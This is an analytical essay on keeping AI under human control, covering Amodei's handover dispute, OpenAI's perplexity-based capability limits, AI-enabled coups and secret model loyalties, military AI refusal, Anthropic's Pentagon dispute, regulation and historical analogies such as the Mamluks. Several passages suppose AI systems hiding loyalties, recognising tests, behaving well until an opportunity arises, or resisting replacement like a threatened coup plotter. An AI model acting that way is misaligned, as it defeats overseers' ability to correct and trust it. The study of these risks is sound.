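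Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that handing government to AI would be a terrible idea, and compared it to autocracy, which people have defended since ancient Greece and Rome as faster and more effective than democracy. He argued that even if autocracy did have those advantages, they would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and that the same applies to AI. Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026) reports the comparison. He distinguished handing over government from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable and could save many lives. He added that no single authority should decide how much to automate, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Rejects AI Governance for Human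 Control*.

The report and the denial can both be largely true, because the report mainly describes what some employees believe, while the denial mainly describes what Amodei advocates. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Axios stood by its report. But Axios's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how common the belief is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements. He called the claim about surrendering decision-making power "at best quite the uncharitable framing", since anyone who lets an AI system write code has given it some decisions. He also doubted that the slide, which he dates to 2023, had gone through full corporate approval.

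Some of Amodei's earlier remarks favour handing particular decisions to AI. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that his reply did not address these remarks. The remarks are consistent with his distinction if he meant tasks like driving. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with it. The passage suggests, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using standards derived from human values.

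The distinction between tasks and government is useful, but some work is both. Software that decides who receives a welfare payment performs a task and also governs the people who apply. It seems more informative to ask whether people could still understand the system's record, overrule its decisions and take the job back. The same question applies to AI systems that build their successors. Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to do this fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding, but he doesn't say how much autonomy would be safe. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times.

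Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, sided with him on this, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a more basic criticism of Amodei, arguing that if AI is as important as he says, a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether anyone should build it.

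Mowshowitz extends the criticism to most AI companies, which he thinks know that handover is unpopular and not a good solution but have no better one. He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last. One comes from Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who would use aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep any misaligned ones too weak to be dangerous. Barak accepts that this won't succeed on the current path. It would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Not building superintelligence is the only plan Mowshowitz considers both different from handover and no more likely to fail.

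His charge is fair to the extent that promising to keep people in control does not provide a way to do it. But his own plan is unstable in some of the same ways, because a ban on superintelligence would also need someone to define the limit, detect violations and stop a rival who ignored it.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

On 30 November, OpenAI offered the beginnings of such a limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* credits to Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and OpenAI. The essay argues that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. It proposes limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards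 before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The proposed limits address Pettit's problem more directly than a promise not to give AI political power, because they restrict the gap in ability itself.

The company's preferred yardstick, used alongside other tests, is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every fragment that might come next. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next, then

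log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*.

Suppose a model gave the right fragment a probability of 50% the first time and 12.5% the second. Its log-perplexity is 1.39, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports scores on the company's own computer code. The table adds Microsoft's score on the same test. The table's last column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave the correct fragment, assuming the companies use natural logarithms, as is usual.

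| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Perplexity has advantages as a basis for limits. Developers can measure it while training a model, so they could stop before crossing a limit. It also stays useful longer than an exam that models learn to pass. Pachocki argues that better prediction has repeatedly brought new abilities, from fluent conversation to advanced mathematics.

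The main weakness is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it drastically more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. If regulators in 2023 had banned any model that scored much better than GPT-4, they would have allowed GPT-5.2. A developer that reached a limit on perplexity could still make its systems more powerful in other ways.

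The score also doesn't show how a model compares with people. OpenAI gives no figure for a human, and human programmers don't show their ability by guessing the next fragment of a program. A limit on perplexity could slow AI down, but someone would still have to work out separately how far ahead of people a system with a given score is.

Setting the limit in the right place would also be hard. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, and he expects smaller improvements near it to bring larger gains in intelligence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

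Comparing companies is easier. Scores depend on the test documents and on how each developer divides text into fragments. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it divided text the same way and OpenAI let it use the same test. Regulators could require something similar, but they would have to keep the test secret, since a developer could improve its score by training on the answers.

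The requirement for passing the first threshold is more promising than the yardstick. OpenAI says the requirement should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers could test a new monitor by training models to misbehave in secret and counting how many it catches. The monitor might still miss kinds of misbehaviour the researchers hadn't thought to plant, but a developer would at least have to show that it could oversee its models, whatever their perplexity.

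The limits would also have to bind every serious competitor. OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September, at a significant competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. A company that expects its rivals to cheat has a strong reason to cheat first, so inspectors would need access to the models during training. Someone would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough to loosen a limit. If the companies decided, they would be judging their own work while losing money every day they kept the limit in place. If governments decided, they would gain a great deal of power over which AI everyone else could have.

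## The view that the people who control AI are the main danger

Some writers worry more about the people who control AI than about AI escaping human control. They argue that an AI system that always obeys could be more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses, because it would obey a dictator as readily as anyone else. If they are right, solving the control problem could make things worse when the people in charge would misuse AI.

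### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

Rulers have always had to worry that their soldiers, police and clerks might stop obeying. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Clerks can refuse more quietly, for example by deliberately losing a list of names.

Suppose a president needs 20 commanders for a coup, and each is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Replacing 10 of them with machines that always obey raises the chance to about 35%, and if machines replace all 20, the president no longer needs any commander's consent.

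Real commanders watch one another, and a ruler can dismiss the ones he distrusts. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and the army went in anyway. Refusal is therefore an unreliable check, but the possibility of it still gives rulers a reason to be careful about what they order. They would lose that reason if their forces could not refuse.

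### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could help a few people, such as heads of state, military leaders or the heads of AI companies, take control of a country.

The most direct way for a leader to seize power is to replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. The leader might weaken courts and elections step by step, without ever announcing a coup, as fewer people were in a position to object.

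Another route is for someone inside an AI company to give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. At the delivery company, this would be like a programmer training the routing software to send the best-paid jobs to his brother. If governments and armies adopted such a model, the loyalty would spread with it. The loyalty could also pass to later models if the company used AI to build them.

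A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design. A plotter would normally need to recruit many experts, any of whom might reveal the plot. With thousands of copies of a capable model, a company's leaders could get the same work done without telling anyone.

The paper's proposed safeguards address these routes:

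- Developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and apply this rule to their own executives.
- Outside auditors check models for secret loyalties, and strong security prevents insiders from tampering with training.
- Developers record how their staff use the most capable models, and share access to those models with several independent institutions.
- Governments set rules for the legitimate use of AI and make sure that no single person commands the systems used by the army and police.

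Most of these safeguards need the cooperation of the people they are meant to restrain. Those people may be more willing to accept limits early on, while nobody knows who will have the best AI and everyone has some reason to fear it will be a rival. The audits also depend on methods that cannot yet rule out a hidden goal.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make a takeover by misaligned AI easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time. The two dangers can therefore arise together, even though a disobedient system would be of little use to a plotter.

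### A system that judges its orders

An AI system that refuses unlawful orders limits what its owner can do. But it has to decide which orders are unlawful, and people have less control over it as it decides more for itself.

Let *q* be the chance that an order is unlawful, as far as the system can tell. Let *H* be the harm from obeying an unlawful order and *L* the harm from refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less harm on average when *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *L*, or

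*q* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

If refusing a lawful order is as bad as obeying an unlawful one, a military AI system should refuse only orders that are more likely unlawful than not. If obeying an unlawful order would be 99 times worse, as it might be with an order to fire on a crowd, the system should refuse when there is even a 1% chance that the order is unlawful. With a threshold that low, an enemy could paralyse an army by forging just enough evidence to make its lawful orders look suspicious.

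Refusing an order is different from resisting the person who gave it. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd still leaves the general in command of everyone else, whereas a soldier who arrests the general has decided a political question himself. An AI system could similarly decline an order, report it to a court or legislature, and still let people shut it down, which would leave it very little power to impose its own judgment.

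The owner of an AI that refused an order could still retrain it until it obeyed. The refusals of an army of machines protect nobody if a general can retrain the machines overnight, but if nobody can retrain them, any mistake in which orders they refuse is permanent. The best compromise is probably to divide the power to retrain, as Madison divided the powers of government, for example by requiring the army, a court and a committee of the legislature to agree. This would also slow down corrections, which could be dangerous in a war.

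Even with that safeguard, a model's refusal would be a different kind of check from a soldier's, because human commanders judge an order separately, while copies of the same model would all judge it in much the same way. Whoever trains the model therefore has great influence over what a whole army will refuse to do.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US government

A 2026 dispute over what an AI company may refuse to do for its own government raised many of these questions. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of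 War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a rule that allows all lawful uses might allow a great deal of surveillance. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, mainly because today's models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

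The government's main argument was about authority. President Trump said that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It could therefore object to the restrictions on principle without wanting to do what they forbid.

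According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The agency seems to have been the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem. On the second point, Amodei says that the company has never objected to a particular military operation.

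Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. That day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, which restricted defence contractors' use of its technology. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because they treated the company as a danger and its product as essential. They are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that might refuse its demands.

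In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, whereas the law in the California case concerns an "adversary".

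The appeals court's majority also held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't change the model after delivery. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

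Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

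If the majority's reading stands, a government can treat a model's trained reluctance as a defect in its supplies. Suppliers could then lose government business for training models to refuse, which would make it harder to preserve refusal as a political check. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor would also be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

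The government's concern about accountability is still serious. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help with a war its managers dislike. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concern broad categories of use. But another company's chief executive might draw the line elsewhere, and voters could not remove him.

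This argument seems stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Elected officials can test a weapon, decide whether it is reliable enough, and answer to voters if it fails. Voters can't easily judge a secret surveillance programme, and officials might use it against the people who are supposed to hold them to account. However, Anthropic's restrictions were weak protection even before the dispute. They existed only in a contract, and the company couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude.

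### Whether wide access is safer

Another way to prevent abuse is to stop any one company or government from controlling the best AI. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, considers centralised control a greater danger than rogue AI. In 2023 he wrote that if campaigns about the risks of AI succeeded, a few companies would end up controlling it, and that this would be a catastrophe. He expects people to get much of their information through AI assistants, so he thinks a democracy needs many different assistants for the same reason it needs a varied press. He favours open models, which anyone can download, run and change.

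The main reply is that wide access makes AI harder to restrain. A developer can't recall a model once its files are public, and users can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, add that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor.

Open models also don't give everyone equal power, even though everyone gets the same files. A government that can afford to run a million copies of a model would still be far ahead of a newspaper that can afford ten. Open models would still help the newspaper, because nobody could cut off its access or secretly change how its copy behaves.

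How widely an AI capability is shared should depend on how many people it takes to misuse it. Surveillance of a whole country requires enormous resources, so the people most able to abuse it are those already in power, and concentrating the capability makes that abuse easier. But a single malicious user might be enough to misuse a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. Sharing access among several institutions, as *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes, is a middle option between concentrating a capability and giving it to everyone. A legislature or a court would have AI as good as the president's, though someone would have to choose the institutions.

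### What governments can enforce

The companies that build AI models may need outside restraint, whether their models are open or closed. The European Union has the strongest general powers to restrain them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

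New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Other states have pursued their own rules, including Illinois with SB 315.

In September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. A company can also pause its own work, as OpenAI did that month after its agents got around restrictions, but it also decides when to start again.

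| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Large fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| RAISE Act | Large developers whose models operate in New York | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Bad publicity |
| A company's own pause | That company | Nothing, unless its staff, investors or customers object |

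The deterrence condition from earlier shows why the size of the fines matters. Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of $30 billion could save $300 million by skipping a safety review. The largest EU fine would be $900 million, which would deter the company if the chance of paying it was above a third. A fine of $3 million would not deter the company even if it were certain to pay. New York's law may still work through reputation, since a published safety plan gives staff, journalists and courts a standard to hold the company to.

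None of these arrangements deals well with the danger of a coup. The AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which covers many of the systems a coup would need. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the White House Accord, but an official chosen by the president is badly placed to restrain him.

### Why no company can slow the others

Rosenbacke and colleagues start from September 2026, when Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down and Altman, among other heads of leading AI companies, agreed. Each company can slow only its own work, and one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. The paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026, and many of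 them run for years.

Suppose five AI companies are each deciding whether to race. Racing earns a company 50 but adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which every company would lose 1,000. This raises the racing company's own expected loss by 20, so it comes out 30 ahead by racing, whatever the others do. But if all five race, the chance of disaster rises by ten points. Each company then gains 50 but expects to lose 100, which leaves it 50 worse off than if none of them had raced.

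A penalty of more than 30 on any company that raced would solve this problem, provided that it applied to all five and inspectors could tell who was racing. Without a penalty, a company that slows down gives up 50 and reduces the chance of disaster by only two points. In this example, a company would pause voluntarily if its own work became dangerous enough to cost it more than 50 in expected losses. Some risks are like this, such as the risk that an AI system attacks its owner's computers. A voluntary pause is less likely when the risk falls mostly on the public.

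Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the first step is to establish who has the authority to stop a dangerous project. They want every company to say publicly who inside it can do so, who outside it can check that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check the results. They would also require companies to name a person for each important decision and to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop.

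Rosenbacke and colleagues are not satisfied with evaluators who can inspect a company but cannot make it do anything. Amodei has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and compares them to bank supervisors. But a bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can ask questions, then issue warnings, then give orders, including an order to freeze a product. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a fund shared by the companies and give them a contractual right to stop a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability. The person holding that right would not report to the chief executive. That person could also refuse an order from the chief executive to misuse the company's AI, if the list covered that misuse.

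Bank supervision also shows how this can fail. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as a reminder that supervisors have to use the powers they hold. A company can ignore a warning if it knows no order will follow. The researchers accept that a contract would only be a start and that lasting supervision needs a law.

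For now, they ask companies only to publish the answers. Any company could do this without slowing down, so the proposal is easy to adopt, but it would barely change the incentives in the example. It would mainly help with later agreements, because companies are more likely to accept a shared limit, such as the capability thresholds OpenAI has proposed, if they can see who in a rival company could break it. Rivals have accepted inspection before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

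A government could end the race between AI companies within its borders by merging them into one national project. But this would give a few officials exclusive access to the most capable AI, which is one of the conditions that make a coup easier. Supervisors who can stop a project but cannot use its models pose less of a threat. They might stop too much work or take bribes to stop too little, but they could not turn the models against the public. The risk grows if the same government can both remove the supervisors and give orders to the models.

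## Whether a weaker party can control a stronger one

A state can enforce the orders of the people who supervise an AI company, so they don't need to be strong themselves. But a superintelligence might be stronger than the state. Yampolskiy and Aguirre think a weaker party could not control it for long. People who hope to build corrigible systems, or to bargain with ones that aren't, think control might last. Hobbes is little help here because he assumed people were roughly equal. But people have often had to control something stronger or more knowledgeable than themselves, and they have sometimes succeeded.

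### Why armies obey

Few governments could win a fight against their own army. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) defines the resulting problem as how to have an army strong enough to do anything its civilian leaders ask but obedient enough not to turn on them. A few countries, such as Costa Rica, have avoided this problem by having no army, much as a developer could avoid the control problem by building only weak AI systems.

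Civilian leaders usually know less about war than their generals. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes control in a democracy as a chain in which the public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. It quotes Feaver's view that civilians are "still rightfully in charge" even when they are less expert. This view justifies civilian control but doesn't explain why generals accept it.

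In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington relied on professional loyalty to keep the military under civilian control. He recommended *objective control*, which gives officers wide freedom in military matters so that they develop a professional ethic and stay out of politics. As the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains, he expected such officers to serve any civilian group that gained legitimate authority. He thought the alternative, *subjective control*, in which civilians intrude on military matters, would lead to lost battles.

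Objective control is a kind of motivation selection. It is hard to test because if a professional army seized power, Huntington's defenders could say it had never been truly professional. The Ashbrook Center reports that Eliot Cohen and Feaver found American practice very different from Huntington's ideal. American civilians have often interfered in military affairs, yet the army has never overthrown them, so obedience doesn't seem to depend on leaving officers alone.

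Feaver's book *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilians and soldiers as principal and agent. Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and officers choose whether to "work" (do what the civilians want) or "shirk". Shirking usually takes milder forms than a coup, which can include exaggerating the cost of an operation the officer dislikes, leaking a plan to the press, or carrying out an order slowly. An officer is more likely to work if he shares the civilians' aims, or if he expects them to catch and punish him for shirking.

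But it is not obvious how civilians can punish someone who commands an army. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy in the Korean War. Truman didn't have to overpower him, because MacArthur's officers accepted that the president had the right to replace him and began taking orders from his successor. So Feaver's punishments work only if most officers already have some of the loyalty that Huntington described. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) looks back on 30 years of American experience and stresses the importance of such norms.

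An AI system would have to acquire this norm in training. Truman also had to remove only one general, and thousands of other officers had no particular wish to keep him. If all the officers had been copies of MacArthur, the order would have been much harder to enforce.

### When an army would rather not rule

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a grave threat makes ruling less attractive to generals, because after a coup they would have to face the enemy themselves. They say this effect is missing from the common assumption among scholars that a dangerous enemy makes a coup more likely because the ruler has to strengthen the army to fight it.

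In their model, an army's strength *s* is its general's competence multiplied by its resources. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, and the threat has a strength of *T*. The general has a chance of *s*/(*s* + 1) of winning a coup, and a chance of *s*/(*s* + *T*) of defeating the threat. Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving the ruler is worth *b*, defeat is worth nothing, and attempting a coup costs *c*. A coup pays when

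[*s* / (*s* + *T*)] × [*s* / (*s* + 1) − *b*] > *c*.

The table applies this condition to two armies, using values from the paper's illustrations (*b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.30, and threats of 1 and 4).

| Army's strength | Threat | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty | What the general does | Army's chance of defeating the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Small (1) | 0.14 | 0.17 | Stays loyal | 67% |
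| 2 | Large (4) | −0.08 | 0.08 | Stays loyal | 33% |
| 4 | Small (1) | 0.34 | 0.20 | Attempts a coup | 80% |
| 4 | Large (4) | 0.10 | 0.13 | Stays loyal | 50% |

A ruler who knows the size of the threat is safe from a coup, because she can build a weaker army for a small threat and a stronger army for a large one. She is at risk when only the general knows the size of the threat. If she builds the stronger army and the threat turns out to be small, he will try to overthrow her. If she builds the weaker army and the threat is large, it will be loyal but will probably lose. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats themselves, causes disloyalty.

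This is discouraging for people who want to control AI, because a system that forecasts better than its owners would usually have the general's advantage. The model's result on capability is more encouraging. Since strength is competence multiplied by resources, a general with a competence of 16 needs resources of 1/8 to reach a strength of 2, and one with a competence of 1,600 needs only 1/800. McMahon and Slantchev therefore advise rulers to hire able officers and give them less, rather than waste resources on incompetent ones. This resembles the advice, discussed earlier, to limit what an AI system is connected to rather than how intelligent it is. But the model assumes that the general has only the resources the ruler gives him, whereas a very capable AI system might find its own.

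Armies can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have less reason to save the ruler from an uprising. An AI system that expected to keep running whoever won might likewise make little effort to defend its owner.

### How often armies take power

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

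An analysis of the same dataset up to 2023, *coups and regimes*, counts 491 attempts, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses its own definitions, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of about 54%. Coups have become more frequent in Africa, where *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts 11 between 2020 and 2025. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne announced that larger updates would substantially revise their data, so the totals may change.

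About half of coup attempts succeed, but civilian control fails much less often than that, because plotters can choose their moment and most armies never try. The 491 attempts took place over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of about 4% for attempts and 2% for successful coups. Rates vary widely by country and type of regime. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, while South Africa has had none since 1950. Military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years but over 22% of coups, whereas regimes run by a dominant party account for 22.6% of country-years and 16.7% of coups. *coups and regimes* attributes the difference to how dominant parties share power and settle who will succeed the leader.

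The analysis also models the plotters' decision. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit of success and *C* the cost of failure, a coup is worth attempting when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

It treats *B* and *C* as roughly equal because nobody can measure them, which makes the threshold 50%, close to the observed success rate. That step is weak, since two unmeasurable quantities need not be equal. The formula is still useful when someone has little to lose. If the loss from failure is a ninth of the gain from success, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify an attempt. Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president in 1971 while the president was trying to remove him from his command, so he also stood to lose a great deal by doing nothing. An AI system that expected its owner to replace it would be in a similar position.

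Rulers who distrust their army often build a separate guard, which then becomes another danger. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tiani commanded the Presidential Guard for 12 years before deposing the president in July 2023. According to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*, the guard has since received the best equipment and the safest postings, while ordinary units have taken heavy losses fighting jihadists. In August 2026 young soldiers from those units mutinied in the capital, and Tiani's forces regained control only with Russian help.

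McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that a grave and well-known threat should keep soldiers loyal, but these soldiers mutinied while fighting one. The model treats the army as a single general, so it leaves out soldiers who think their rulers are getting them killed. Tiani survived because he had an outside ally, but people facing a superintelligence could call only on other AI systems.

### Soldiers raised to be loyal

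The Mamluks are probably the closest historical parallel to training an AI system for loyalty. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of young Turkic slaves from the steppe north of the Black Sea. His officers converted them to Islam, trained them for years and then freed them to serve as elite soldiers. They had no relatives or property in Egypt, so they depended on the sultan and one another.

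Al-Salih died in November 1249, during an invasion by French crusaders, and his Mamluks helped defeat the invaders and capture King Louis IX the following spring. But al-Salih's son and heir, Turanshah, had begun promoting his own followers over his father's men. About a month after the victory, the Mamluks killed him. They and their successors ruled Egypt until 1517, and kept importing young slaves to renew their ranks.

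The Mamluks' training had made them loyal to al-Salih and to their comrades, but he needed them to be loyal to whoever lawfully succeeded him. The two kinds of loyalty looked the same while he was alive. The AI system that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests is a similar case. The timing also fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, because the Mamluks killed al-Salih's successor, Turanshah, only once the crusaders were no longer a serious threat. But one case proves little, and Turanshah had given them other reasons to act when they did.

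This doesn't show that training for loyalty always fails. Muslim rulers used slave soldiers for about a thousand years, presumably because these soldiers were often more reliable than the alternatives. Developers can also test loyalty in advance, whereas al-Salih could not test what his soldiers would do after he died. Developers can tell a model that the company has a new owner, or that a court has replaced its managers, and see whose orders it follows. If it obeys the wrong people, they can retrain it. But the model may recognise the test, and if a mistake is discovered only after the model can resist correction, it could be as permanent as the Mamluks' takeover.

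### Experts whom few people can check

Legislators control central banks even though the banks understand monetary policy better. In Britain the government sets an inflation target of 2%, and a separate statistics office measures inflation. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter explaining why. When inflation passed 11% in October 2022, voters could see that the bank had missed its target. Judging how much of this was the bank's fault was much harder, but economists outside the bank had the training to debate it.

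New Zealand's parliament has also rewritten its central bank's objectives, adding employment in 2018 and removing it in 2023 after a change of government. In an extreme emergency, the British Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on interest rates for a limited time. It has never done so, but the bank could not block such an order.

Patients are in a weaker position than legislators, because they can learn little about a surgeon from one operation. Suppose an average surgeon loses 2% of patients and a bad one loses 4%. Over 100 operations, the average surgeon can expect two deaths, but the bad surgeon has about a 23% chance of doing at least as well. Over 1,000 operations, where the average surgeon can expect 20 deaths, that chance falls below 0.1%. So hospitals have to pool results that no single patient could interpret, and someone has to be willing to act on them.

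Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, raised concerns about children's heart surgery there from around 1990, but the operations continued for years. The public inquiry later found that 30 to 35 more babies died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have been expected at a typical unit. Parents could not have worked this out, so they depended on a rival expert who could see the results and risk his career to report them.

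Track records should be easier to collect for AI systems than for surgeons, because a model can do thousands of similar tasks in a day. For tasks with quick and visible results, such as reading scans when a later biopsy can confirm the reading, people may be able to control a system that is much better at the task than they are. But a track record predicts future conduct only if the agent keeps behaving in the same way. Unlike a bad surgeon, who performs badly week after week, a system waiting for a better opportunity could have a perfect record until it acted.

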